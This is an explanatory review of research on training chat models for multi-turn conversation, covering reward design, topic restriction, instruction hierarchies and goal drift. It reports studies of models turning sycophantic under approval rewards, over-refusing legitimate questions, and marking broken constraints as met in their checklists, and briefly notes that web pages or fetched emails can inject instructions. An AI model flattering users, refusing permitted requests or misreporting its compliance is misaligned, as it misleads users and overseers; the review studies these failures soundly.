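Simulated users can be made more difficult without becoming more realistic. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained tool-using agents with simulated users whose replies arrived with information missing. These agents did no better with such users than agents trained with users whose replies arrived complete.

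Developers also have to decide how to add up progress over a conversation. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, gave rewards r_t at each turn in settings such as booking travel or working out what a user wants, and compared two ways of scoring the whole:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad R_{\text{discounted}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$$

With γ below 1, the second score gives more credit for early progress. They found that the choice of overall score mattered more than how finely they divided credit between turns. A γ far below 1 would presumably bring back the bias against clarifying questions, since their benefit comes later.

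### When the reward isn't the user's goal

A reward can cover the whole conversation and still leave out something the user cares about. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to find the relevant parts of a program from vague requests. Their simulated users had preferences about the interaction, such as not wanting any questions. Rewarding only the task result raised the agent's task score from 38.6 to 56.8, but its score for respecting those preferences fell from 69.1 to 57.4.

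They then added penalties for breaking a preference and for asking questions the user couldn't easily answer. The task score stayed almost as high, at 56.3, and the preference score rose to 89.3. The same conflict between finishing the task and respecting the user's preferences could arise in open-domain chat, though this experiment didn't test it. For example, a Spanish tutor rewarded only for test results might drill a learner who wanted relaxed conversation.

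Approval is a riskier reward because users can approve of replies that work against what they asked for. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that uses a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. In the method's standard set of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 50% and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each mix.

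The trained models were tested on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model sided with 34% of these at-fault posters without mentioning any fault of theirs. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised this rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Training without such users left it almost unchanged.

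The change raised endorsement by 11 points even when at-fault posters asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask. The model had no information during training about which users wanted validation, so it became more agreeable with everyone.

To check whether the model had become worse at recognising fault, the researchers used two standard measures from signal detection theory:

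$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

H and F are the shares of not-at-fault and at-fault posters that the model endorses, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it endorses posters more readily. Raising the share of validation-seeking users by 50 points lowered c by 0.46 but didn't lower d′.

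Replacing the emotional reward with a judge's rating of the whole conversation did not remove the effect. The judge had access to the users' reactions but not their private wishes. Giving the model each user's goal during training caused a different problem. The model endorsed users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault.

These results come from simulated users and mostly one small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants. But commercial assistants have had the same general problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering.

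There is less evidence about rewarding time spent chatting. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) reports that flattery can increase engagement in the short term, but too much can tire or repel users. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes, as a possibility to test, how agreeable replies could bring someone back to discuss the same personal conflict and reveal more each time. A reward for longer sessions would also reward the Spanish tutor for keeping a learner talking after they had learned to order the meal, while CollabLLM's length penalty would discourage this.

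## How is a model taught to stay within a topic set by a developer?

Developers can teach a model to stay within a topic by training it on conversations in which the user strays from the topic and the model declines to follow. Training on about a thousand such conversations made a small model better at staying on topic than GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained on them. Questions close to the topic remain hard because the model can wrongly refuse them or wrongly answer them.

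### Why helpfulness training gets in the way

In preference training, a judge who doesn't know the developer's limits will usually prefer an answer to a refusal. For example, if someone booking a flight asks about beaches, a list of beaches helps them more than a refusal.

Suppose, for illustration, that a training set has 10,000 pairs of replies to harmless questions, and in each pair one reply answers and the other declines. Judges prefer the reply that declines in only 50 pairs, because of the system prompt. A model that always answers would match the judges' choice in 99.5% of pairs, so training does little to teach it when to decline.

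Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse the same kinds of request everywhere, so it doesn't teach the model to follow topical limits that vary by app. For example, one app may allow questions about football scores while another forbids them. As Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) point out in *CantTalkAboutThis*, developers define these limits themselves in ordinary language, so the model has to read them from the system prompt each time.

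System prompts seldom spell out topic limits. The prompts that Sreedhar and colleagues generated for their study averaged five or six instructions about how the conversation should proceed, two or three about permitted subjects, and only one about a forbidden subject.

### Training on conversations with distractors

Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia chose nine domains, including health, banking, travel and taxes. GPT-4 Turbo suggested 60 scenarios for each domain, such as scheduling an eye exam, and wrote a detailed system prompt for every scenario. A language model then wrote two conversations per scenario that kept to the prompt, for a total of 1,080 conversations. The researchers made one version of the collection with GPT-4 Turbo and another with the open model Mixtral.

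Next, the model wrote five distractors for each conversation and chose where to insert each one. In one example, the assistant has just booked a flight and the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. The training reply to every distractor was the same: "I am sorry! I can only answer questions related to the scenario."

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and a 43-billion-parameter Nvidia model on these conversations. They left banking out of the training data and tested the models on it, so a model could not do well just by remembering which banking questions to refuse.

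The machine-written distractors turned out to be easy to spot. The researchers therefore had two experts in dialogue systems write five harder ones for each of 20 banking conversations. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision P (the share of refused messages that really were distractors) with recall R (the share of distractors that the model refused):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Model | Distractors refused | On-topic messages answered | F1 |
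|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16.1% | 100% | 0.278 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.5% | 99.7% | 0.675 |
| Nvidia 43B, tuned on GPT-4 Turbo's version | 74.7% | 99.5% | 0.840 |
| Nvidia 43B, tuned on Mixtral's version | 94.9% | 96.7% | 0.870 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned on Mixtral's version | 81.0% | 99.5% | 0.885 |

The published precision and recall of the tuned Llama model give an F1 of 0.880, not 0.885, but the difference doesn't affect the ranking. GPT-4 Turbo answered nearly half of the distractors, while the tuned Llama model answered about a fifth and still replied to almost every legitimate message.

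The Nvidia model tuned on Mixtral's version caught the most distractors but also refused 3.3% of the on-topic messages. Mixtral had sometimes labelled legitimate questions as distractors, and the researchers' filter may have missed a few of these errors. Such errors can't fully explain the refusals, because the Llama model trained on the same version refused only 0.5%.

### Beaches are harder to refuse than books

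Sreedhar and colleagues give an example of an assistant that is only allowed to help with booking flights and has just confirmed one to Miami. If the user then asks it to recommend a good book, the change of subject is obvious. But a question about the best beaches near Miami follows naturally from the booking, and a human travel agent would probably answer it.

To refuse the beach question, the model has to detect that its instructions cover flights and not holidays, without relying on a sudden change of vocabulary. The experts' distractors were more often of this kind than GPT-4 Turbo's, and their embeddings were closer to those of the preceding message. The experts' distractors also broke a wider range of rules. Two-thirds of the machine-written distractors strayed from the permitted subject, but only about a third of the experts' did. The others broke rules about forbidden subjects, tone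 or the order of the conversation.

Scores were much lower on distractors written by experts than on those written by GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 fell from 0.815 to 0.675, and the F1 of the Nvidia model tuned on GPT-4 Turbo's conversations fell from 0.993 to 0.840. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step about whether a message was off topic, as a separate task, raised its F1 only to 0.727, and the extra step would delay every reply.

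Some of the experts' distractors are debatable. In one conversation, a customer who is closing a bank account asks how many pending transactions they have. The test counts this as a distractor, so a model gets credit for refusing to answer. A real customer would find that refusal unhelpful, because a pending payment could easily matter when closing an account.

The test is also small, with about 100 distractors from one domain. The researchers scored replies by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario", so a model that declined in its own words could be counted as having answered. This scoring probably favours the tuned models, because they had been trained on a set refusal thousands of times, while the untuned models were only instructed to use a set phrase.

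A fixed refusal is easy to score but abrupt. Sreedhar and colleagues also generated replies that lead the user back to the task. For example, when a user making an international transfer asks how banks choose security questions, the assistant says the questions protect the user and returns to resetting their password. This sounds more like what a competent bank employee would say, but it would be harder to detect with a list of phrases.

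### Do newer models stay within their limits?

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt set out permitted and forbidden behaviour, a standard refusal and examples. Every assistant received 50 legitimate questions in English and 3,351 factual questions, unrelated to its job, from an academic exam benchmark. The researchers also disguised the exam questions to look relevant.

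Their overall score is the harmonic mean of A, the share of legitimate questions answered, and R, the average of the two refusal rates:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

GPT-5, for example, refused 98.4% of the plain off-topic questions and 63.4% of the disguised ones, so its R is 80.9%. With A at 99.1%, its score is 89.0. The table shows some of the English results.

| Model | Legitimate answered | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
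|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

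Lei and colleagues conclude that every model they tested remains highly unsafe in this respect. That fits most of the open models but is hard to reconcile with two scores above 97. Claude 3.5 Haiku's result is also strange, since it refused ten times as many disguised questions as plain ones. It may have treated a plain exam question as one it was clearly meant to answer.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may understate what current models can do. The scores may also overstate how well any model handles borderline questions, like the one about beaches. The test contains few of these because the off-topic questions came from an exam and three annotators had to agree before a question counted as legitimate.

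Letting a model reason before it answers had no consistent effect. Of seven Qwen-3 models of different sizes, five refused fewer plain off-topic questions with reasoning switched on. The 32-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 96.5% to 37.9%, while the 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 81.9% to 99.5%.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal means declining a request that the model should have answered. GPT-4o mini refused 35% of the legitimate questions in OffTopicEval, and Mistral refused 27%. If a bank's assistant refuses a customer's question about the bank, its ability to refuse off-topic requests, such as exam questions, doesn't help that customer.

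Wrongly refusing legitimate messages matters more in practice than the overall score reflects, because most people use a bank's assistant to ask about banking. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 messages are plainly off topic and the rest are legitimate. At the rates in the table, Mistral would catch all 20 but refuse about 263 of the 980 legitimate messages. Llama-3.3 would answer about six off-topic messages and refuse about four legitimate ones. Llama-3.3 would therefore make about 10 mistakes and Mistral about 263, although Llama-3.3's overall score is 26 points lower.

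Lei and colleagues found that adding a line after each user message telling the model to focus on the system prompt can reduce off-topic answers. With this line, Llama-3.3 refused 98.4% of plain off-topic questions and 85.4% of disguised ones, and still answered 98.3% of legitimate ones. But with the same line, the share of legitimate questions answered fell from 96.7% to 56.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 73.7% to 37.1% for Gemma-3 (27B). Developers can check for this effect by testing the line on legitimate questions as well as off-topic ones.

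The researchers also tried activation steering, using a direction that separates following the system prompt from following an inverted version of it. They describe the benefit as small, though three models' scores rose by 3 to 17 points on two assistants. Those gains may be optimistic because they came from the best layer and strength found in a search. *EnSToM* (2025) develops a version of steering for keeping to a topic, using the CantTalkAboutThis conversations.

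### Ranking the developer above the user

A model can recognise that a question is off topic and still answer it because the user asked. To prevent this, developers train models to follow an order of authority like OpenAI's, which researchers call an instruction hierarchy.

One way to teach a model to stay on topic is to train it on preference pairs. For example, the system prompt might restrict the model to recipes while the user asks for football scores. The preferred reply follows the system prompt, and the rejected one follows the user's request. Training can use the same loss that Zhang and colleagues used to teach models to ask clarifying questions, with a different rule for choosing the preferred reply.

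*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarises other methods. Some use reinforcement learning on conflicts, and some change the model so that every token carries a mark of its source. In the second approach, the input for token i becomes

$$x_i = E(\text{token}_i) + S(\text{role}_i)$$

where E is the usual embedding of the token and S is a learned vector for the system, the user or outside data. Without S, the model has to work out who wrote a passage from a label that may be hundreds of tokens earlier.

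Just describing the ranking in the prompt does little. In IHEval, a test the same paper cites, models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and telling them the ranking hardly helped. Lei and colleagues' reminder did work with Llama-3.3, perhaps because it came immediately before the reply and pointed to one particular set of instructions, which may be easier to act on than a general rule.

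In another study, *Control Illusion*, models responded more to signs of social authority in an instruction's wording than to its official rank. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), that study combined 100 tasks with six pairs of conflicting constraints and tested each pair in both directions, for 1,200 prompts. Testing both directions matters because a model that tends to give short answers would appear to follow the system prompt whenever it asked for one.

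The same paper notes that OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. In OffTopicEval, gpt-oss-120b still answered about 20% of plainly off-topic questions, and the 20-billion-parameter version answered 43%. Training a model on this hierarchy evidently doesn't guarantee that it will stay on topic.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) offers a possible reason. Existing training sets contain conflicts over constraints, such as which language to use, but lack cases in which the system prompt and the user's request have entirely different goals. Current models handle those cases poorly. A recipe app whose user asks for sports news seems to be such a case. The researchers generated 9,544 preference pairs with conflicting goals to compare training on them with training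 on 6,306 pairs of the older kinds, using Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B.

*Position, Role or Label?* reports that the best of 13 models scored only 42.7% on ManyIH-Bench, a 2026 hierarchy test, but those tasks have up to twelve ranks of instruction, and an app with a topical limit needs only two. The paper also describes *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which covers 37 model variants and 2,336 scenarios. Models that reliably put the system prompt above the user did not necessarily resist conflicting instructions in the output of tools, such as an email the model had fetched. A recipe assistant that declines a user's request to discuss football could still discuss it if a web page told it to.

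Training on conflicts could also make a model overly cautious with ordinary requests, so newer tests include harmless controls. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks five sources of instruction and tests all 10 possible pairs. It matches each conflicting prompt with a version in which compatible text replaces the conflicting text. A model that refuses both versions has learned to refuse instead of learning the ranking.

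### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow developers to restrict

OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers restrict what a model discusses, as in the recipe and airline apps described earlier. They differ more in what they promise users who ask about a restricted topic.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI says it wants to give developers broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. In one example, a developer wants a shop's AI assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the approved reply says no plainly and offers to describe similar items. Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version, which discusses at greater length how to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording. This matters for the beach question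 because a developer who wrote "help customers book flights" might welcome a sentence about beaches, but one who wrote "discuss bookings only" would not.

Under the 2025 text, the model should refuse only when the chain of command requires it, which also protects users from unnecessary refusals. OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, and it encourages but doesn't require outside developers to do the same. Mowshowitz reports that these red-line principles did not change in 2026.

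Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows operators to limit what Claude helps with, but not to turn it against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should also point them to emergency services or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

Suppose a user of a recipe app writes that they have eaten a walnut cake and their throat is swelling. Anthropic's constitution directly tells the model to refer the user to emergency services. OpenAI's model should presumably do the same, but it would get there by inferring what the developer would want. Mowshowitz describes a similar but broader difference: OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

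### How narrow should the limits be?

Developers have good reason to keep a model on topic, because they pay for every reply and customers may hold them to what it says. Sreedhar and colleagues mention a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for a dollar. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that can't recognise an obviously off-topic question shouldn't be trusted with more complicated rules.

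This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because their test didn't measure whether models that answer off-topic exam questions also break more serious rules, and a model may reasonably treat a harmless question as less important. They also cite the case in which Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake, but that mistake concerned the airline's own fares, so a topical limit would not have prevented it.

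The strongest objection to narrow limits is that users' needs don't divide neatly into topics. Someone closing a bank account needs to know about pending payments, and someone booking a flight may be choosing dates around the weather. OpenAI's argument from competition works only if users can tell that the developer caused the refusal and can easily go elsewhere. Users often can't see the system prompt, and someone dealing with their own bank or a government office may have no alternative. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that the same training could be used to impose biases or predefined answers.

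How strict a model should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the probability that a question is outside the limit, refusing is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{refuse}}}{C_{\text{refuse}} + C_{\text{answer}}}$$

where C_refuse is the cost of refusing a legitimate question and C_answer is the cost of answering a forbidden one. For a flight-booking assistant, a stray answer about beaches does little harm. If it costs a quarter as much as a wrongful refusal, the assistant should refuse only when it is more than 80% sure that the question is out of bounds. For an assistant whose developer has ruled out personal tax advice, a stray answer might cost four times as much as a wrongful refusal, and the threshold falls to 20%.

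## Does the model keep to the goal in long conversations and when the user changes it?

Recent chat models get only a little worse at keeping to the goal when a conversation simply gets longer, but much worse when the user explains the goal piece by piece or revises it along the way.

A model can lose a goal the user still has, or keep following one the user has dropped. For instance, the Spanish learner might ask the model to play a waiter and find it writing paragraphs in English by the tenth reply. Or the learner might say, "Let's practise buying train tickets instead", and the model might keep playing the waiter. Researchers call both failures "drift", although a remedy for one can make the other worse. Repeating the original request at every turn should help a model that loses goals, but it could also make the model keep following that request after the user changes the goal.

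### Two chatbots and a hidden test question

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt; for example, one had to sound joyful while the other had to reply in French.

To score a round, the researchers went back to it and replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The test questions never became part of the conversation, so they couldn't influence later rounds.

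The researchers wrote 100 system prompts and averaged the scores over 200 conversations. The scores fell gradually across the eight rounds, and the model also began to follow its partner's instructions. The researchers ruled out those instructions as the cause of the decline after a further check in which the partner had no system prompt.

### Does falling attention cause the drift?

When a model writes a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much it draws on that token. The model has many attention heads that do this in parallel, and the weights in each head add up to 1. Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt's share of these weights shrinks as the conversation grows. They defined the share as

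$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|}\alpha_{t,i}$$

where |s| is the number of tokens in the system prompt and α is the weight on token i when the context has t tokens.

The researchers tracked π(t) for one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the model spread its attention evenly, π(t) would be |s|/t and would fall smoothly with each new token. Their explanation, worked out for a simplified model, is that the model's own words stay close to the directions already in its internal state, while the user's words add new ones.

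This evidence shows only that attention and instruction-following decline together, as the researchers acknowledge. They therefore tried an intervention called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that they all still sum to 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2.

Forcing a model to attend to its prompt can make it worse at other things, so split-softmax was compared with two alternatives at settings that caused equal losses on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as either alternative did. One alternative repeated the system prompt before the user's messages. The other amplified the prompt's effect on the next-token probabilities, using the formula that *DIAL* later adopted. This second method worked very well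 in the first round but poorly in later ones.

The intervention supports the attention explanation less strongly than it first appears to, because increasing attention to the prompt could help the model follow it even if attention had never fallen. Split-softmax also did best early in the conversation, while plain repetition did better in the later rounds, where attention should have fallen furthest. But repetition gives the model more copies of the prompt to attend to, so this result doesn't refute the explanation.

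### One task, given whole or in pieces

A model can also lose a goal when the user reveals it in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 tasks, including programming, mathematics and summarising, into pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per turn. The answer seems to be three hours until the user mentions melting, which makes it five, so a model that has already answered "three" has to revise its answer.

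Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each form, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Their scores were 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces. When the researchers put all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

To find out what had changed, the researchers split performance into two parts. If S is the set of scores from repeated attempts at one task,

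$$\text{ability} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

where P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability is therefore the score on a good attempt, and unreliability is the gap between a good attempt and a bad one. Giving the task in pieces lowered ability by 16% but raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad attempts at the same task then differed by about 50 points.

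The models could still do most of the tasks, but they often made a mistake and didn't recover. Laban and Hayashi found that the models proposed full solutions too early, guessed at missing information, and then relied on their own wrong answers. Training on single replies would encourage this. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for unfounded assumptions. Even when the software picked tokens without randomness, a gap of about 30 points remained between good and bad attempts.

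Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that lost ability isn't the main problem, but they dispute the emphasis on unreliability. They blame a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets it. The two accounts seem largely compatible, because a model that guesses at the user's meaning will guess correctly only some of the time.

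Few real users reveal their needs as strictly as Laban and Hayashi's simulated user. However, in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a task into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it into more pieces made little difference.

*Hy-MultiTurn* covers longer conversations in Chinese, of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and asks more than 40 turns later for easy flowers to keep at home, so the model should leave out lilies, which are toxic to cats. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. The researchers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so models should do better in ordinary conversations.

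### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that models don't keep getting worse as a conversation goes on. They measured drift as

$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t)$$

which compares the test model's next-token probabilities at turn t (q) with those of GPT-4.1 (p), their stand-in for a model that keeps to the goal. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

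In one experiment, open models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, so it measured drift in simulated users, not assistants. In both experiments, drift fluctuated around a steady level instead of climbing as the conversation went on.

The researchers then fitted the change from one turn to the next in the rewriting task:

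$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

D* is the level at which drift should settle. They interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards this level. But if drift varied at random around a fixed average, b would be near −1 without any such force, and four of their six estimates lie between −0.96 and −1.25. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that any deviation from D* would change sign and grow by 44% each turn instead of settling. The data support the claim that drift didn't rise steadily over these short conversations, but they provide little evidence about why.

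The simulated customers kept to their goal and character at a stable but poor level, averaging between 2.7 and 2.9 on a five-point scale.

Dongre and colleagues disagree with Laban and Hayashi less than the papers' titles suggest. Laban and Hayashi found that the damage appears by the second turn and that models don't recover, while Dongre and colleagues found no further decline. A model that goes wrong early, then neither recovers nor gets worse, would produce both results. The gradual decline that Li and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with a plateau, as is the drop that Xenos and colleagues measured over 20 turns with a written instruction. Both experiments used older or smaller models than the best current ones.

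### Restating a rule while breaking it

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested whether models keep to fixed constraints while they develop a research idea. Each of 38 briefs set five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources. Seven models worked on the briefs, either in a single reply or over six turns. In the neutral six-turn version, the user only said "Continue." In the pressure version, the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or another component, but never withdrew a constraint. A fourth version added reminders. The four versions had 2,116 runs in total.

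Kruthof scored two of the models turn by turn. Under pressure, the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that broke or stretched a constraint rose from 42.1% at the first turn to 78.9% at the second, then more slowly to 86.8% by the fifth. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1%. Flash-Lite's sharp rise followed by a near-plateau partly supports Dongre and colleagues, but its proposals kept getting more complicated after the second turn.

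After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also had each model restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, which the models did almost perfectly. But with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, between 7.9% (GPT-5.4) and 93.4% (Llama-3.3-70B) of a model's final proposals under pressure departed from a constraint that it could restate. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

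The high failure rates exaggerate the practical problem, because a proposal fails if it stretches just one of eight constraints, and Opus classed about nine in ten of the failing proposals as stretches. Human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single reply.

The models hadn't forgotten the constraints in any ordinary sense, though attention decay could still play a part if a model uses the constraints when asked about them but not while writing. The model may also give the latest request too much weight. A user who asks for another component may well accept a higher budget, but the model should point out the conflict. The five commercial models did this in two of their 282 departures from the constraints. In their closing checklists, they listed the affected constraint in 229 cases, marked it as met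 in 223 of them, and never flagged it as broken.

### When another model wrote the earlier replies

Apps sometimes switch models in the middle of a conversation, for instance after an upgrade or an outage. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect for every pairing of nine models. Model A wrote all the replies except the last, model B wrote the last one, and the researchers compared the score s with that of a conversation B had written alone:

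$$\Delta_{A\to B} = \text{mean}\big(s_{A\to B} - s_{B\to B}\big)$$

The study used 200 conversations from each of two tests. One adds formatting and wording rules over three turns, and the other has ten linked questions about a passage.

On the rules test, GPT-5-nano's success rate rose by 13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by about 8 points when GPT-5-nano had written them. The score on this test partly reflects how well the first model followed the rules, so it overstates the effect on the second. The passage test scored only the last answer, and switching models changed that score by at most about 4 points in either direction. Still, 16 of the 72 switches on that test made a statistically significant difference, compared with about four expected by chance.

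The passage was still in the context, so the second model could have checked it. Khraishi and colleagues think the second model sometimes treated the earlier answers as settled and stayed consistent with them. That fits Laban and Hayashi's finding that models rely too heavily on their own earlier responses, and suggests they do the same with answers another model wrote.

### When the user revises the goal

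Unlike a distractor, a revision from the user is an instruction that the model should obey. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a test of such revisions called IntentFlux. It treats the user's goal as a set of requirements G, which the user can edit in three ways:

$$\text{add: } G \cup \{g\}, \qquad \text{delete: } G \setminus \{g\}, \qquad \text{replace: } (G \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

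For example, a user might ask for a program in one language, add a constraint, switch to another language and then withdraw the constraint. At the end, the user asks for the answer without restating which requirements still apply. The researchers kept a withdrawn constraint in the test only if following it would change the grade.

Eight recent models earned full marks on 58–64% of the 125 tasks when they received the final requirements in a single message, but on only 18–26% in the most heavily revised conversations.

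Those conversations were also long, so the researchers ran a control with the same number of turns but no revisions. The user gave every requirement in the first message and afterwards just confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score was 73.4 out of 100, compared with 77.8 for the single message and 46.9 for the matching conversations with revisions. Length alone lowered the score by only about 4 points. The remaining 26.5 points reflect both the user's changes of mind and the need to gather requirements over several turns, which Laban and Hayashi had already shown to be difficult. The control involved neither.

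In many failed conversations, the model correctly left out the deleted requirement but made another mistake. On tasks that required writing software commands, a common mistake was putting the new value in the wrong place. As the number of revisions increased, scores on those tasks rose slightly, from 65.7 to 70.5, while scores on one set of programming tasks fell from 58.2 to 27.3.

### Following the latest request too readily

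*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in 490 everyday scenarios with a simulated user who reacts to what the model writes. The best model, Kimi-K3, passed 59.6% of the scenarios, but results varied widely between categories.

| Category | What the model has to do | Average passed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful constraints | Apply the current requirements after corrections and withdrawals | 92.0% | 87–96% |
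| Constraint collision | Satisfy requirements given at different times | 57.4% | 49–79% |
| Preference override | Put a firm requirement above a general preference | 57.2% | 48–73% |
| Goal shift | Return to an unsettled decision before helping with the next step | 25.0% | 11–54% |
| Scope creep | Notice that a growing plan has exceeded the user's means | 24.6% | 10–44% |

The stateful category most directly tests whether a model keeps following a requirement that no longer applies. In one scenario, a dinner guest with a shellfish allergy cancels, so the model should stop warning about shellfish. The high scores suggest that current models can drop a requirement when the change is clear and the final task is simple. IntentFlux has harder tasks and more edits, which probably explains much of the difference in results between the two tests.

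The goal-shift category tests whether a model goes along with a new request too easily, not whether it clings to an old goal, as the name might suggest. In one scenario, a graduate asks whether a plan to find eight freelance clients within three months is realistic, and the model points out problems with the workload and prices. The graduate then says they are ready to visit the first shop and asks whether there is anything else to think about. To pass, the model has to return to those problems before helping with the visit.

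When the researchers put everything into one message, models passed about 81% of the stateful cases they had previously failed, but only 1 of 64 goal-shift cases. Spreading the information over a conversation therefore doesn't seem to be what makes the goal-shift cases hard. These cases mostly test whether a model will challenge a plan, and people can reasonably disagree about how often it should, since the graduate, for example, may have heard the warning and decided to go ahead anyway.

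### Which remedies work?

The table compares remedies that Laban and Hayashi tested on GPT-4o with ones that Zhang and colleagues tested on two other models. Scores are out of 100. The last column gives the model's score without a remedy when the user states the whole goal in one message. The two groups of results are best compared by how much of the gap to that score each remedy closes.

| Remedy | Model | Without | With | Whole goal at once |
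|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's requests at every turn | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 |
| Repeat them once, at the end | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 |
| List them in a new conversation | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 90.9 | 93.0 |
| Keep a rolling summary | Qwen3.5-122B | 36.7 | 35.4 | 77.8 |
| Keep an updated list of requirements | Qwen3.5-122B | 36.7 | 46.7 | 77.8 |
| Train the model to track changes | A 35-billion-parameter model | 29.6 | 46.1 | 74.5 |

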